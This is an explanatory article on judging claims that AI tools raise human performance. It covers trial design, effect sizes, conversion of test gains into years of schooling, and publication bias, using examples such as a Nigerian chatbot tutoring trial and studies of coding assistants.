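# How to weigh claims that AI makes people much more capable

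## What it means to say that AI makes people more capable

Uplift is how much better people do a task with artificial intelligence (AI) than they would without it, using whatever else they have. Most studies of uplift concern large language models, the systems behind coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Schools and employers want to know whether these tools help people learn and work. Governments and AI companies also want to know whether the tools would help an amateur do something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon.

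Four reported results show the range. Pupils in Nigeria made "nearly two years of typical learning" in six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot (World Bank, *From chalkboards to chatbots*). Programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set task in 55.8% less time than programmers without it (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). Experienced developers took 19% longer over their own tasks when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices with only the internet (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

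The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, thinks AI probably helped such developers more by early 2026, but considers its newer data too unreliable to show how much.

### Three kinds of gain

The Nigerian figure comes from a pencil-and-paper test that pupils took without the chatbot, after the programme had ended. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the World Bank's claim, reports the results. In the other three studies, people could use the AI while they worked.

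| Study | Who took part | Outcome | AI at hand during the test or task? | What the comparison had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues | Secondary pupils, about 15 years old | Score on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills | No | Ordinary lessons, no after-school sessions |
| Peng and colleagues | Freelance programmers | Time to finish one set task | Yes | Internet search and any other usual source |
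| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers doing 246 of their own tasks | Time per task | Yes, if they wanted it | Usual tools and search engines, no generative AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biology | Score on eight sets of biology problems | Yes | Internet search with AI features off |

Assisted performance is how well someone does while using the AI, and unassisted skill is how well they do when it is not available. One can change without the other. A pupil who copies a chatbot's answers may hand in excellent homework and learn nothing, while a pupil who has had a good tutor keeps some of the benefit after the tutor leaves. A school mostly cares about unassisted skill, but an employer or someone planning an attack may be content with assisted performance as long as the tool keeps working.

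How well an AI performs alone is a poor guide to what people achieve with it. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 0.49 for AI models working alone and 0.25 for novices who had AI models to help them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the assisted novices did better, scoring 0.28 against 0.21 for the best model alone. Tests of models alone, usually called benchmarks, involve no human participants, so they cannot show what access to a model does for a person. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) firmly distinguishes benchmarks from tests of people using AI, because people in the AI industry often call both "evaluation".

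### Better than what?

Uplift is the difference between what a person did with AI and what the same person would have done without it. Nobody can observe both, so most of the work in an uplift study goes into finding a good stand-in for the unobserved outcome, which is called the counterfactual.

In studies of what AI adds, the comparison group works without AI but usually still has other tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, notes that researchers often let this group keep basic internet access. This makes sense if the question is what AI adds for people who already have search engines. If the group has no internet access either, the study measures the combined value of AI and the internet. But if people in the group use a commercial chatbot at home, the study compares AI use with somewhat less AI use.

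The word "uplift" also suggests that the effect will be a gain. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, call it a misnomer for this reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or nil. "Uplift" is still the established term, so a loss is called "negative uplift".

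Once the comparison is settled, evaluators must still decide what counts as doing better. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says this notion "is not well defined" and is hard to turn into a measurement. The right test depends on the attacker. For a low-skilled attacker working alone, the paper suggests, success might mean completing a laboratory procedure with limited, low-quality supplies and no new equipment.

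### A small invented trial

Suppose sixteen people take a twenty-question quiz. Eight of them, chosen at random, may use a chatbot during the quiz, and the other eight may not.

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 11 |
| Without the chatbot | 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 10 |

Drawing from a hat makes this a **randomised trial**, a study that assigns people or tasks to treatment or comparison by chance. If people had chosen for themselves, the chatbot group might have attracted more keen or technically minded people, who would have scored differently even without the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. The groups can still differ by luck, but the likely size of that difference can be calculated.

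The eight people without the chatbot are the **comparison group**. Their results show what would have happened without the chatbot. An earlier quiz taken by the chatbot users could not show this, because people improve with practice and pupils go on learning in their ordinary lessons. Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people. Becker and colleagues decided at random whether to allow AI for each task, so every developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without.

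The chatbot group did better by one point. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with, and the usual measure of that is the **standard deviation** (SD). The comparison group's scores differ from their average of 10 by −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 28. Dividing by one less than the number of people gives 28 ÷ 7 = 4, and the square root of 4 is 2, so the SD is 2 points. The chatbot group has the same SD.

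The **effect size** is the difference between the averages divided by the SD, here 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5 SD. It lets researchers compare results from a twenty-question quiz with results from a hundred-mark exam. But it also depends on who takes part. If the participants were more similar in ability and the SD were 1 point, the same one-point gain would be an effect size of 1.

Another draw from the hat would have produced a different result. The **standard error** measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the study were repeated. To calculate it for a difference between two averages, we square each group's SD, divide by the number of people in that group, add the two results and take the square root. Here that gives √(4/8 + 4/8) = 1 point, which is as large as the difference itself.

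A 95% **confidence interval** is the range of true effects that fit reasonably well with the data. It runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so in this case from −1 to 3 points. (In groups this small the exact multiplier is 2.14, which widens the interval a little.) Because the interval includes zero, a researcher would report no statistically significant difference, or a **null result**. This doesn't show that the chatbot is useless, since a true gain of 3 points, or 1.5 SD, would fit the data too. Adding people narrows the interval slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. With 800 people in each group, the standard error would fall to 0.1 and the interval would run from 0.8 to 1.2 points. In the Nigerian trial, the effect on the whole test was 0.31 SD with a standard error of 0.068, which gives an interval of about 0.18 to 0.44 SD.

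When the outcome is either success or failure, the **risk ratio** is the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other. If the pass mark on the invented quiz is 13, two of the eight chatbot users pass and one of the eight others does, so the risk ratio is 2 and the headline "Chatbot doubles pass rate" would be true. If the pass mark is 10, six chatbot users and five others pass with the same scores, and the ratio is 1.2. Ratios tend to look most dramatic when success is rare, so it helps to see the two rates as well.

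### People who never open the chatbot

Suppose that the two lowest scorers in the chatbot group, with 8 and 9, never opened the chatbot. Leaving them out because they didn't use it would raise the gain from 1 point to 1.8 without any change in scores, since the remaining six average 11.8. Moving them into the comparison group because they worked without AI would raise the gain to 2.1.

Neither figure can be trusted. People who ignore a chatbot may be busy or discouraged, and might have scored low anyway. The comparison group presumably includes similar people, but nobody can identify them because that group was never offered a chatbot. Removing such people from only one group means the two groups are no longer comparable, which was the purpose of assigning people at random.

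Researchers therefore analyze everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. The result, called the intent-to-treat estimate, measures the effect of offering people AI, including those who forget or refuse to use it. This is often the right measure for someone deciding whether to buy the tool for a whole school or firm.

Estimating the effect of actual use takes one more step. If the offer does nothing for people who ignore it, the whole one-point average gain must come from the three-quarters who took it up, so their average gain is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33 points. If one of the eight comparison people had also secretly used a chatbot, we would divide by the difference in use between the groups, 0.75 − 0.125, and get 1.6 points. This is called the complier average causal effect. It rests on more assumptions than the intent-to-treat estimate, so careful papers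 report both.

People in real trials often do not follow their group assignment. Nigerian pupils with a place on the programme attended 72% of the sessions on average, and some comparison pupils got in because teachers did not turn them away. Peng and colleagues found that five people in the Copilot group had started the task without Copilot. Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues used no AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings. These departures usually make the two groups' results more similar, so the effect of being offered AI is smaller than the effect of using it. Analysing people in their original groups does not help with those who never sit the final test, because they have no score to count. If more of them are missing from one group than from the other, the groups may no longer be alike.

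### Moving between units

Time saved and speed gained are easy to confuse. If a task takes a fraction *r* of the time it used to take, the person works at 1/*r* times the old speed. In the Copilot trial the average time was 71 minutes with the tool and 161 without, so *r* is 0.442 and people worked about 2.3 times as fast with it. The paper describes this as "55.8% faster", which a reader could easily take to mean 1.56 times the speed. For the experienced developers *r* is 1.19, so they worked at about 0.84 times their old speed. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" and "slowdown" properly refer to rates, while their own percentages refer to time.

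As time saved approaches its maximum of 100%, the equivalent speed increases without limit. The confidence interval for the Copilot result runs from 21% to 89% less time, which is equivalent to working 1.3 to 9 times as fast.

The average speedup across tasks can show a gain even when the work takes longer in total. For example, suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, but with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The first is done at 2 times the old speed and the second at 0.5 times, so the average is 1.25, an apparent gain of 25%. But the total time has risen by 25%, from 120 minutes to 150. Total time is the better measure for anyone who wants to know when the work will be finished.

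The biology figure is an odds ratio, so it needs a different conversion. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a success rate of 75% gives odds of 3. On the invented quiz with a pass mark of 10, the odds of passing are 3 with the chatbot and 1.67 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 1.8, although the ratio of the pass rates is only 1.2. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They report accuracies of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.5.

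An effect size can be converted into a change of rank. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD, roughly the Nigerian result, moves a pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 62nd. The same gain moves pupils past fewer others near the ends of the scale, so a pupil at the 90th percentile would rise to about the 94th. On the invented quiz, where the SD is 2 points, 0.3 SD is 0.6 of a question. Converting the gain into years of schooling also requires knowing how many SDs pupils normally gain in a year.

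## Converting test scores into years of schooling

To express a test score gain in years of schooling, researchers divide it by the amount that pupils normally gain in a year:

years of learning = effect size ÷ typical growth in a year

Dividing a gain in standard deviations (SDs) by the number of SDs pupils typically gain in a year converts it into years of schooling. In work summarised in RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), John Pane and Matthew Baird tried this method on data from 100 US schools that had adopted personalised learning, which means fitting lessons to each pupil's needs. Fourth-graders at these schools, aged nine or ten, scored 0.14 SD higher in reading than similar pupils elsewhere. American pupils typically gain 0.36 SD in reading between the spring of third grade and the spring of fourth. Since 0.14 ÷ 0.36 = 0.39, the pupils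 made 1.39 years of progress in one year. In a school year with nine months of teaching, the extra 0.39 is three and a half months.

The claim of "nearly two years of typical learning" in Nigeria comes from the same division, of the trial's effect size by a figure for typical yearly growth. The growth figure usually comes from outside the trial, and the choice of figure can change the answer severalfold.

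### Growth slows as pupils get older

The 0.36 comes from a widely used table of average growth on several US tests. Pupils' growth in reading, measured in SDs, is fastest at the start of school and then falls steeply. The right-hand column shows a gain of 0.1 SD divided by each year's growth.

| School year | Typical growth in reading (SD) | A gain of 0.1 SD, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 1 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
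| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Grade 3 to 4 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Grade 6 to 7 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Grade 9 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 | 1.67 |

The same test-score gain counts as less than a month of schooling for a six-year-old and more than a year and a half for a seventeen-year-old.

Older pupils are still learning, but they take more varied courses, and a general reading test covers less of what they study. At every age, some of the improvement in scores comes from growing up and from life outside school. Pupils also learn unevenly over the year, and their scores may fall over the summer holidays. A "year of learning" therefore has no fixed size, even within one country.

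The growth estimate in the last row of the table, 0.06 SD, also has a margin of error of 0.11 either way, so the true growth could be as high as 0.17 or slightly below zero. A gain of 0.1 SD converts to 0.6 years of schooling if growth is 0.17, ten years if it is 0.01, and minus ten years if it is −0.01. When growth is close to zero, a tiny change in it can turn a modest gain into decades of schooling or into a loss.

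### One effect, six answers

The RAND researchers estimated a year's growth in six ways:

- a flat 0.25 SD for every grade and subject
- the growth for each grade and subject in the US table
- national average growth, from autumn to spring, on the test that the schools used
- national average growth on that test for pupils with similar starting scores
- the average growth of the comparison pupils in the study
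- the growth of an average comparison pupil after adjusting for differences in background.

An analyst could defend any of these methods, although the later ones need fewer assumptions because they use the same test, the same months and eventually the same pupils. In reading, the overall effect of 0.13 SD converted to between 0.23 and 1.13 extra years of schooling, depending on the method. The methods agreed best in sixth grade, where the results still ranged from 5 to 15 weeks.

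In eleventh grade, pupils in the personalised-learning schools scored 0.20 SD lower in reading than comparison pupils. Converting that gap into years of schooling gave absurd results, from −276 to +37 years, depending on how typical growth was estimated. The +37 is positive only because the estimate of typical growth used for it was also negative, about −0.005 SD, and dividing one negative number by another gives a positive one. The −276 came from a growth estimate of less than a thousandth of an SD, and the confidence interval around the −276 extended more than 5,000 years in each direction. As a change of rank, the same result was a fall of 8 or 9 percentile points.

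The researchers then compared years of learning with three other ways of translating an effect size. They wanted a translation to be easy to understand, rest on clear and plausible assumptions, and add little uncertainty. They also wanted it to stay within a believable range, give similar answers whichever method the analyst picks, and use all the data.

| Translation | What an effect of 0.13 SD becomes | Main drawback |
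|---|---|---|
| Years of learning | 0.23 to 1.13 extra years in reading | The answer depends on the growth estimate and has no upper limit |
| Comparison with a known gap or effect | About a fifth of the gap between Black and white pupils | An analyst can pick a flattering comparison |
| Percentiles | An average pupil moves from the 50th to the 56th | Usually assumes that scores follow a bell curve |
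| Passing a threshold | About 3 percentage points more pupils reach "proficient" | Ignores pupils who improve without crossing the line |

Years of learning did worst, and its only strength was that it is easy to understand. The researchers preferred percentiles. An average pupil cannot move more than 50 percentile points in either direction, and the two ways of calculating the move gave nearly the same answers. Dividing an effect by a known gap can also give unreliable results when the gap is small. The reading effect was 1.83 times the gap between urban and rural pupils only because that gap was 0.07 SD, and the ratio had a standard error of 3.16.

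The choice of method can change the projected return on an investment by billions of dollars. NewSchools Venture Fund, which invests in schools, translated an earlier RAND result into 122 extra days of learning a year. It projected that a $4 billion investment in innovative schools would produce benefits of $8 billion to $20 billion. Using methods with fewer assumptions, the RAND researchers got 25 extra days, though they didn't trust that figure either. At 25 days, the investment might at best break even and might return as little as $1.6 billion.

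### Days of learning

Converting effects to days of schooling makes even very small ones sound tangible. The third National Charter School Study reported that typical pupils at US charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, were ahead of similar pupils at other public schools by 6 days in maths and 16 days in reading. The study counted each 0.01 SD as 5.78 days, so these leads were only about 0.01 and 0.03 SD.

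The study gave few details of how it arrived at 5.78 days of learning for each 0.01 SD. *The "Days of Learning" Metric for Educational Evaluation* (Camilli, 2025) tries to reconstruct the figure from national test results. In 2017 the average maths score was 239 in fourth grade and 282 in eighth grade, a difference of 1.21 SD, or 121 hundredths of an SD. Four school years of 180 days make 720 days, and dividing 720 by 121 gives just under 6 days for each 0.01 SD, close to the study's figure.

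Camilli objects that the test's governing board warns against reading a rise in points as a rise in grade level. Growth over four years also combines what pupils learn during the school year with what happens over the summers. In one school district, fourth-graders' maths scores rose by 0.89 SD between autumn and spring, which makes 0.01 SD equivalent to about 2 days. By that measure, the charter study overstated its results threefold, and the lead in maths was 2 days instead of 6.

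One grade in one district is weak evidence for correcting a national study. In the US table, maths scores grow by 0.52 SD between third and fourth grade, which would make 0.01 SD equal to about 3.5 days of schooling. But readers of the charter study had no way to know that other reasonable conversions could reduce 6 days to 4 or 2.

Larger effects can produce impossible results. According to RAND, a 2015 study of online charter schools put their effect on maths at −180 days, the length of a whole school year. The *Washington Post* concluded that it was as if the pupils had not attended school. The figure for Florida was −325 days, which would mean that pupils there learned nothing and forgot most of another year's work. The RAND researchers themselves calculated −128 days nationally, which is still poor but leaves room for some learning.

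### Equivalent years of schooling in poorer countries

The best denominator would come from a test that tracks pupils on a single scale from one grade to the next, but hardly any country has one. In *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, a World Bank working paper, Evans and Yuan (2019) instead used reading scores from urban adults aged 15 to 64 in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. Their analysis covers 10,665 people with one to twelve years of schooling.

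If people with seven years of schooling read slightly better than people with six, the difference between their average scores is an estimate of what the seventh year taught. Averaging such differences over twelve years of schooling gives about 0.15 SD a year. Evans and Yuan also fitted a statistical model that accounts for age and sex, which gives about 0.15 SD a year if it allows for differences between countries and 0.21 if it does not. These figures imply that a gain of 1 SD corresponds to between 4.7 and 6.8 "equivalent years of schooling".

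Evans and Yuan compared adults with different amounts of schooling rather than following pupils through school. People who stay at school longer may have been better readers to begin with, which would make each year of school seem to teach more than it did. Forgetting would have the opposite effect if people with more schooling lost more of what they had learned. School quality may also have changed since the older adults were pupils. Evans and Yuan acknowledge that all three problems may affect their estimates.

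The results for single countries are much less stable than the pooled ones. In Bolivia, 1 SD is worth 13 years of schooling by the simple averages and 6.8 by the statistical model. In Colombia, the simple averages give 4.8 years and the model gives 9.3. Evans and Yuan admit that applying one pooled rate everywhere assumes a consistency that their data do not show, and they offer the metric as a rule of thumb. They also note that it omits the social and emotional skills children gain at school.

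They still think the unit is worth having, because a finance minister or a rural parent learns little from hearing that a policy raised scores by 0.2 SD. In a World Bank blog post, they compare it with the disability-adjusted life year, which health researchers use to add up the years people lose to early death and illness. That measure also rests on strong assumptions and limited data, but it has helped people outside medicine discuss which treatments matter.

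The conversion can also show that gains matter even when critics of education trials dismiss them as too small, as they often do with the average gain. Evans and Yuan found a median gain of 0.13 SD from programmes that give teachers detailed lesson plans and training. Pupils in the five countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in an ordinary year, so by this measure the programmes added between 0.6 and 0.9 years of schooling.

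### The Nigerian figure again

De Simone and colleagues used this method for the chatbot trial. They converted the gain in English, 0.238 SD, into 1.5 years of ordinary schooling, and the gain on the whole test, 0.31 SD, into two years. Both conversions imply that pupils gain a little over 0.15 SD in a year of ordinary schooling. Nigeria was not one of the five countries used to estimate that rate. The researchers could not estimate a rate from the trial itself because pupils took its test only once, at the end.

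Other denominators give other answers:

| Growth in a year (SD) | Where the figure comes from | English gain, in years | Whole-test gain, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Five countries, lower estimate | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.21 | Five countries, higher estimate | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | Flat rate for US schools | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.19 | US reading, grade 9 to 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.06 | US reading, grade 11 to 12 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

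The Nigerian pupils were about 15, so the US figure for grades 9 to 10 is the closest match in age. The gain in English would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 59th percentile, and this result doesn't depend on any assumption about yearly growth.

English is the better outcome to convert, because a rate that comes from a reading test cannot show how many years of school the questions about AI and digital skills are worth. The English and whole-test results are easy to confuse. Barron's *People-centred AI in education* describes the whole-test gain as "roughly 1.5–2 years of typical schooling". In the working paper, 1.5 is the result for English and 2 is the result for the whole test, but written as a range they look like a margin of error. The Nigerian press used the higher figure in a headline, Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students' two-year work to six weeks* (2025).

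The real margin of error is wider. The English estimate has a standard error of 0.068 SD, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.37 SD. At 6.5 years of schooling per SD, that is 0.7 to 2.4 years. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the 6.5 figure.

The same test gain also converts into more years of schooling where ordinary schools teach less. Evans and Yuan estimate that a year of schooling in Finland adds about 0.3 SD in reading, twice their lower figure for the five poorer countries. The Nigerian gain in English would therefore be 1.6 years of schooling at the lower rate and 0.8 years at the Finnish rate, from the same test results. If Nigerian schools became twice as good, the programme would appear half as effective. Evans and Yuan acknowledge that large results in their metric partly reflect the low quality of ordinary schooling. The metric may be just what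 a Nigerian minister needs when choosing between the programme and more of the same lessons, but it doesn't show what the chatbot would do for pupils elsewhere.

The pupils gained in one subject, on questions that matched a few weeks of the curriculum. A year of school covers many subjects, so the figure also doesn't mean that they could skip the next year and a half of school. De Simone and colleagues project that a full school year of sessions, at the attendance they observed, would raise scores by about 1.55 SD. At their conversion rate, this would be ten years of schooling in one, which shows how little the unit resembles real schooling.

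They also report the result in learning-adjusted years of schooling, whose unit is a year in a high-performing school system. If the gain in English lasts one year, it is worth 0.3 of these years. If it lasts through the pupils' three remaining years of school, it is worth 0.9. The same 0.238 SD is 1.5 years in one metric and 0.3 in another. The lower figure implies that pupils in a high-performing system gain about 0.8 SD a year, far more than the 0.3 SD that Evans and Yuan found for Finland.

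### The effect size can mislead too

So far we have held the effect size fixed and varied the number we divide it by. But the effect size is itself a difference in scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which also varies from study to study.

Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, examined 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. David Evans, a co-author, had proposed equivalent years of schooling seven years earlier. Some of the studies counted how many words a child could read aloud correctly in a minute, so researchers can compare their gains directly. One extra word a minute equalled 0.03 standard deviations in one study and 0.55 in another.

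Reading one more word per minute may well reflect a larger gain in skill in some languages than in others. Children start to understand what they read at roughly 35 to 45 words a minute in Setswana or Kiswahili and at 60 to 70 in English. That might explain a twofold difference between tests, but not an almost twentyfold one. Tests in English alone differed nearly fivefold.

Much of the variation comes from children who cannot read at all. In a Ugandan programme, 96% of the comparison children scored zero, so the SD was only about 4 words a minute, and the programme raised scores by 2 words a minute. In a similar Kenyan programme, far fewer comparison children scored zero, the SD was 29 and the gain was 14. Both gains are about 0.5 SD, although the Kenyan gain was seven times as large in words a minute.

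The size of the effect also depends on which group's SD is used. Rossiter and colleagues recalculated the effect of a programme in Yemen using the comparison group before the programme, the comparison group afterwards, and both groups together. The same gain of 3 words a minute ranged from 0.4 to more than 1 SD.

These differences affect which programmes look best. Among 85 positive results, the order by effect size and the order by words gained were broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical. But some programmes ranked very differently on the two measures. One in Yemen came 5th by effect size and 58th by words gained. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* describes a donor choosing between two reading programmes that cost about the same. The reported gains were 0.42 SD for one in Nigeria, separate from the chatbot trial, and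 0.17 SD for one in Colombia. The Nigerian children had learned to sound out 1.5 more letters and read a third of a word more each minute, while the Colombian children read eight more letters and five more words.

Few tests have a unit as clear as words a minute. In most of the peer-reviewed papers that Rossiter and colleagues examined, the researchers had written their own tests. On such tests, one more correct answer could equal a gain of between 0.08 and 0.80 SD. Only 23% of the papers gave both the raw gain and the effect size, so readers of the rest could not check one against the other. Converting an effect size into years of schooling keeps any distortion in it and adds uncertainty, because the effect size has to be divided by an estimate of how much students learn in a year.

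### What to give people instead

Percentiles solve the mathematical problems, but teachers find them less informative than months of progress. Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021), in *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, showed 250 teachers in England five descriptions of the same result, a gain of 0.15 SD on the national maths test for 10- and 11-year-olds. On a scale from 1 to 7 for informativeness, the teachers rated "2 additional months' progress" at 5.0 and the percentile version at 3.3. They gave the highest rating, 5.2, to a change in the pass rate from 79% to 83.2%.

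In a second survey, the researchers presented the same five descriptions to 250 other teachers as if they were five different programmes, and this time asked how effective each one was. When the result was given in months, 71% of the teachers rated the programme above the midpoint of the scale. Only 20% did when it was given as a rise in the average score from 105.0 to 106.1, out of a maximum of 120. These teachers knew the maths test well, so their reaction to the scores was probably more realistic. Months appealed to them because the unit was easy to grasp, but it also made a small gain look bigger.

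Lortie-Forgues and colleagues suggest reporting results in more than one unit, such as months alongside test scores. Rossiter and colleagues would keep effect sizes but add the raw gain and the spread of scores used to calculate them. Where possible, they would also report how many more children reached a useful level, such as reading fast enough to understand a passage. The level should suit the language, and this count should not be the only result reported, because a child who goes from reading nothing to reading 20 words a minute has made real progress even if they haven't reached the level.

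If analysts insist on reporting years of schooling, the RAND researchers recommend taking typical growth from the study's own comparison group and always giving a confidence interval. They also recommend never converting where typical growth is small, as it usually is for older pupils. Camilli would use growth within a single school year, preferably for the grade in question, and print the effect size next to the figure in years.

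A fuller account of the Nigerian result in English would start with how many more questions the pupils answered correctly, then give the gain as 0.24 SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 59th percentile. Any figure in years would be a range of 1.1 to 1.6, with a note that these are years in schools where pupils learn about half to two-thirds as much as in Finland.

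## Why published trials overstate effects

The effect sizes that analysts convert into years of schooling mostly come from published studies, which are not a fair sample of all studies. A trial that finds a large, statistically significant gain is more likely to be published than one that finds little. This distortion, called publication bias, makes treatments look better than they are, especially in fields where trials are small.

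### How significance inflates a small effect

Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD, and a trial of it has a standard error of 0.15 SD. To be statistically significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.29 SD. An accurate estimate of 0.10 SD would therefore not be significant, and any significant estimate of a gain would be at least about three times the true effect.

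If 1,000 teams ran this trial, their estimates would form a bell curve around 0.10 SD. About 98 teams would find a significant gain, averaging 0.36 SD. About four would find a significant loss, averaging 0.34 SD, even though the tutor helps. The other 898 would find nothing significant. Small trials can therefore exaggerate harm as well as benefit, and one that finds striking harm from AI deserves as much suspicion as one that finds a striking benefit.

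The average of all 1,000 estimates is still about 0.10 SD, but the published average is too high if journals favor significant gains. Suppose they publish every significant gain and one in ten of the other results. Then 188 trials appear in print, just over half of them with a significant gain, and their average effect is 0.22 SD, more than twice the true effect. Pooling them gives a narrow confidence interval, from about 0.20 to 0.25 SD, that excludes the true effect.

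The table repeats the calculation for trials of other sizes, again with a true effect of 0.10 SD. The figures apply to trials in which researchers assign pupils individually to two groups of equal size.

| Pupils in each group | Standard error (SD) | Smallest significant gain (SD) | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 6% | 0.57 |
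| 89 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.14 |
| 2,222 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 92% | 0.11 |

With 35 pupils in each group, even the smallest statistically significant gain is nearly five times the true effect. The exaggeration almost disappears when each group has more than 2,000 pupils, because an accurate estimate is then usually significant.

Selection can also happen inside a study. A team may measure several outcomes, or try several statistical models, and report only the result that reached significance. The reported estimate then partly reflects luck, even if every trial is published.

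### Trials that funders publish whatever the result

Two large funders try to prevent both kinds of selection. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance (NCEE) in the United States require evaluators to register their measures and analyses in advance, and they publish every result. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) collected 141 of these trials, with 1.2 million pupils in total. The average effect was 0.06 SD and the median was 0.03 SD. John Hattie's well-known synthesis of more than 800 earlier reviews had put the average effect in education at 0.40 SD.

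Publication bias cannot explain all of that gap. The commissioned trials use broad tests, draw on varied schools and usually compare a programme with other active teaching. They also tend to count pupils who were offered the programme but didn't take part. Each of these choices lowers the effect size, even when every trial is published.

The trials were also less precise than their size suggests. The median trial had 2,386 pupils, but evaluators often assign whole classes or schools rather than individual pupils. Pupils in the same school resemble each other, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated pupils. The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so a typical trial needed an estimated effect of about 0.15 SD, two and a half times the average effect, to reach significance. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged that in 40% of the trials, the data were inadequate for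 distinguishing a programme that works from one that doesn't. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the analysis to EEF trials published up to 2025 and found no appreciable improvement in precision.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos estimated how much of a similar gap comes from selective publication. They studied nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation that encourage people to do something, such as get vaccinated. *RCTs to Scale* (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two US "nudge units", whose records included trials that never became papers. The published nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

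*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (Bartoš and Maier, 2024) surveyed more than 68,000 meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. It found the most severe publication bias in economics, followed closely by environmental science and psychology, and the least in medicine.

### What counts as a large effect in education

Researchers have long judged effects by a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Matthew Kraft of Brown University proposed a different scale for trials that measure the results of school programmes with standardised tests, on which an effect below 0.05 SD is small and one of 0.20 or more is large. The median effect in the trials he based it on was 0.10 SD, but it was 0.24 in studies with up to 100 pupils and 0.03 in those with more than 2,000. A 2022 paper by Evans and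 Yuan also found a median of 0.10 SD in low- and middle-income countries.

Simpson, in *On the misinterpretation of effect size*, objects to Kraft's scale because the averages behind it include results that are little more than noise, and because losses cancel out gains in those averages. Among 271 effects from the EEF and NCEE trials, the average size was 0.09 SD, ignoring direction. Among the 55 that a researcher might have counted as real, it was 0.20 SD. Some of those 55 programmes probably worked better than the rest, but luck also helped make their results significant, so a benchmark made only from such results would be too high.

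Simpson also thinks it is a mistake to treat an effect size as a property of the programme. He compares it to the size of an object in a photograph, which depends on the zoom and where the photographer stands. A researcher can get a larger effect size from the same programme by choosing pupils who are more alike or by testing them sooner. On this view, an effect of 0.2 SD in one trial and 0.1 SD in another is little evidence of which programme is better. Few funders can wait for two trials that match in every respect, but the objection is a good reason to compare effects only between trials with similar tests and similar pupils.

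### Tests that match the lessons

The choice of test makes a particularly large difference. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared the methods of hundreds of education studies in 2016 and, as Simpson notes, found effects about twice as large on researcher-made tests as on standardised ones. Researcher-made tests are written for the study and usually stay close to what the treated group was taught. Cheung and Slavin also found larger effects in small trials than in large ones.

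Simpson illustrates this with an extreme thought experiment. A researcher teaches one group a single fact, teaches the other group nothing, then tests both on that fact. Everyone in the first group answers correctly and everyone in the second gets it wrong. Scores don't vary within either group, so the SD is zero and the effect size is infinite, even though the pupils learned only one fact. More realistically, a course on adding fractions will have its largest effect on a test of adding fractions. The effect will be smaller on a test of fractions in general, and smaller again on a general maths exam, because more of the questions have nothing to do with the course.

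A narrow test is a fair way to check whether pupils learned what a programme taught. But comparing the result with one from a national exam, or converting it into years of schooling, is misleading.

### Bloom's two sigma

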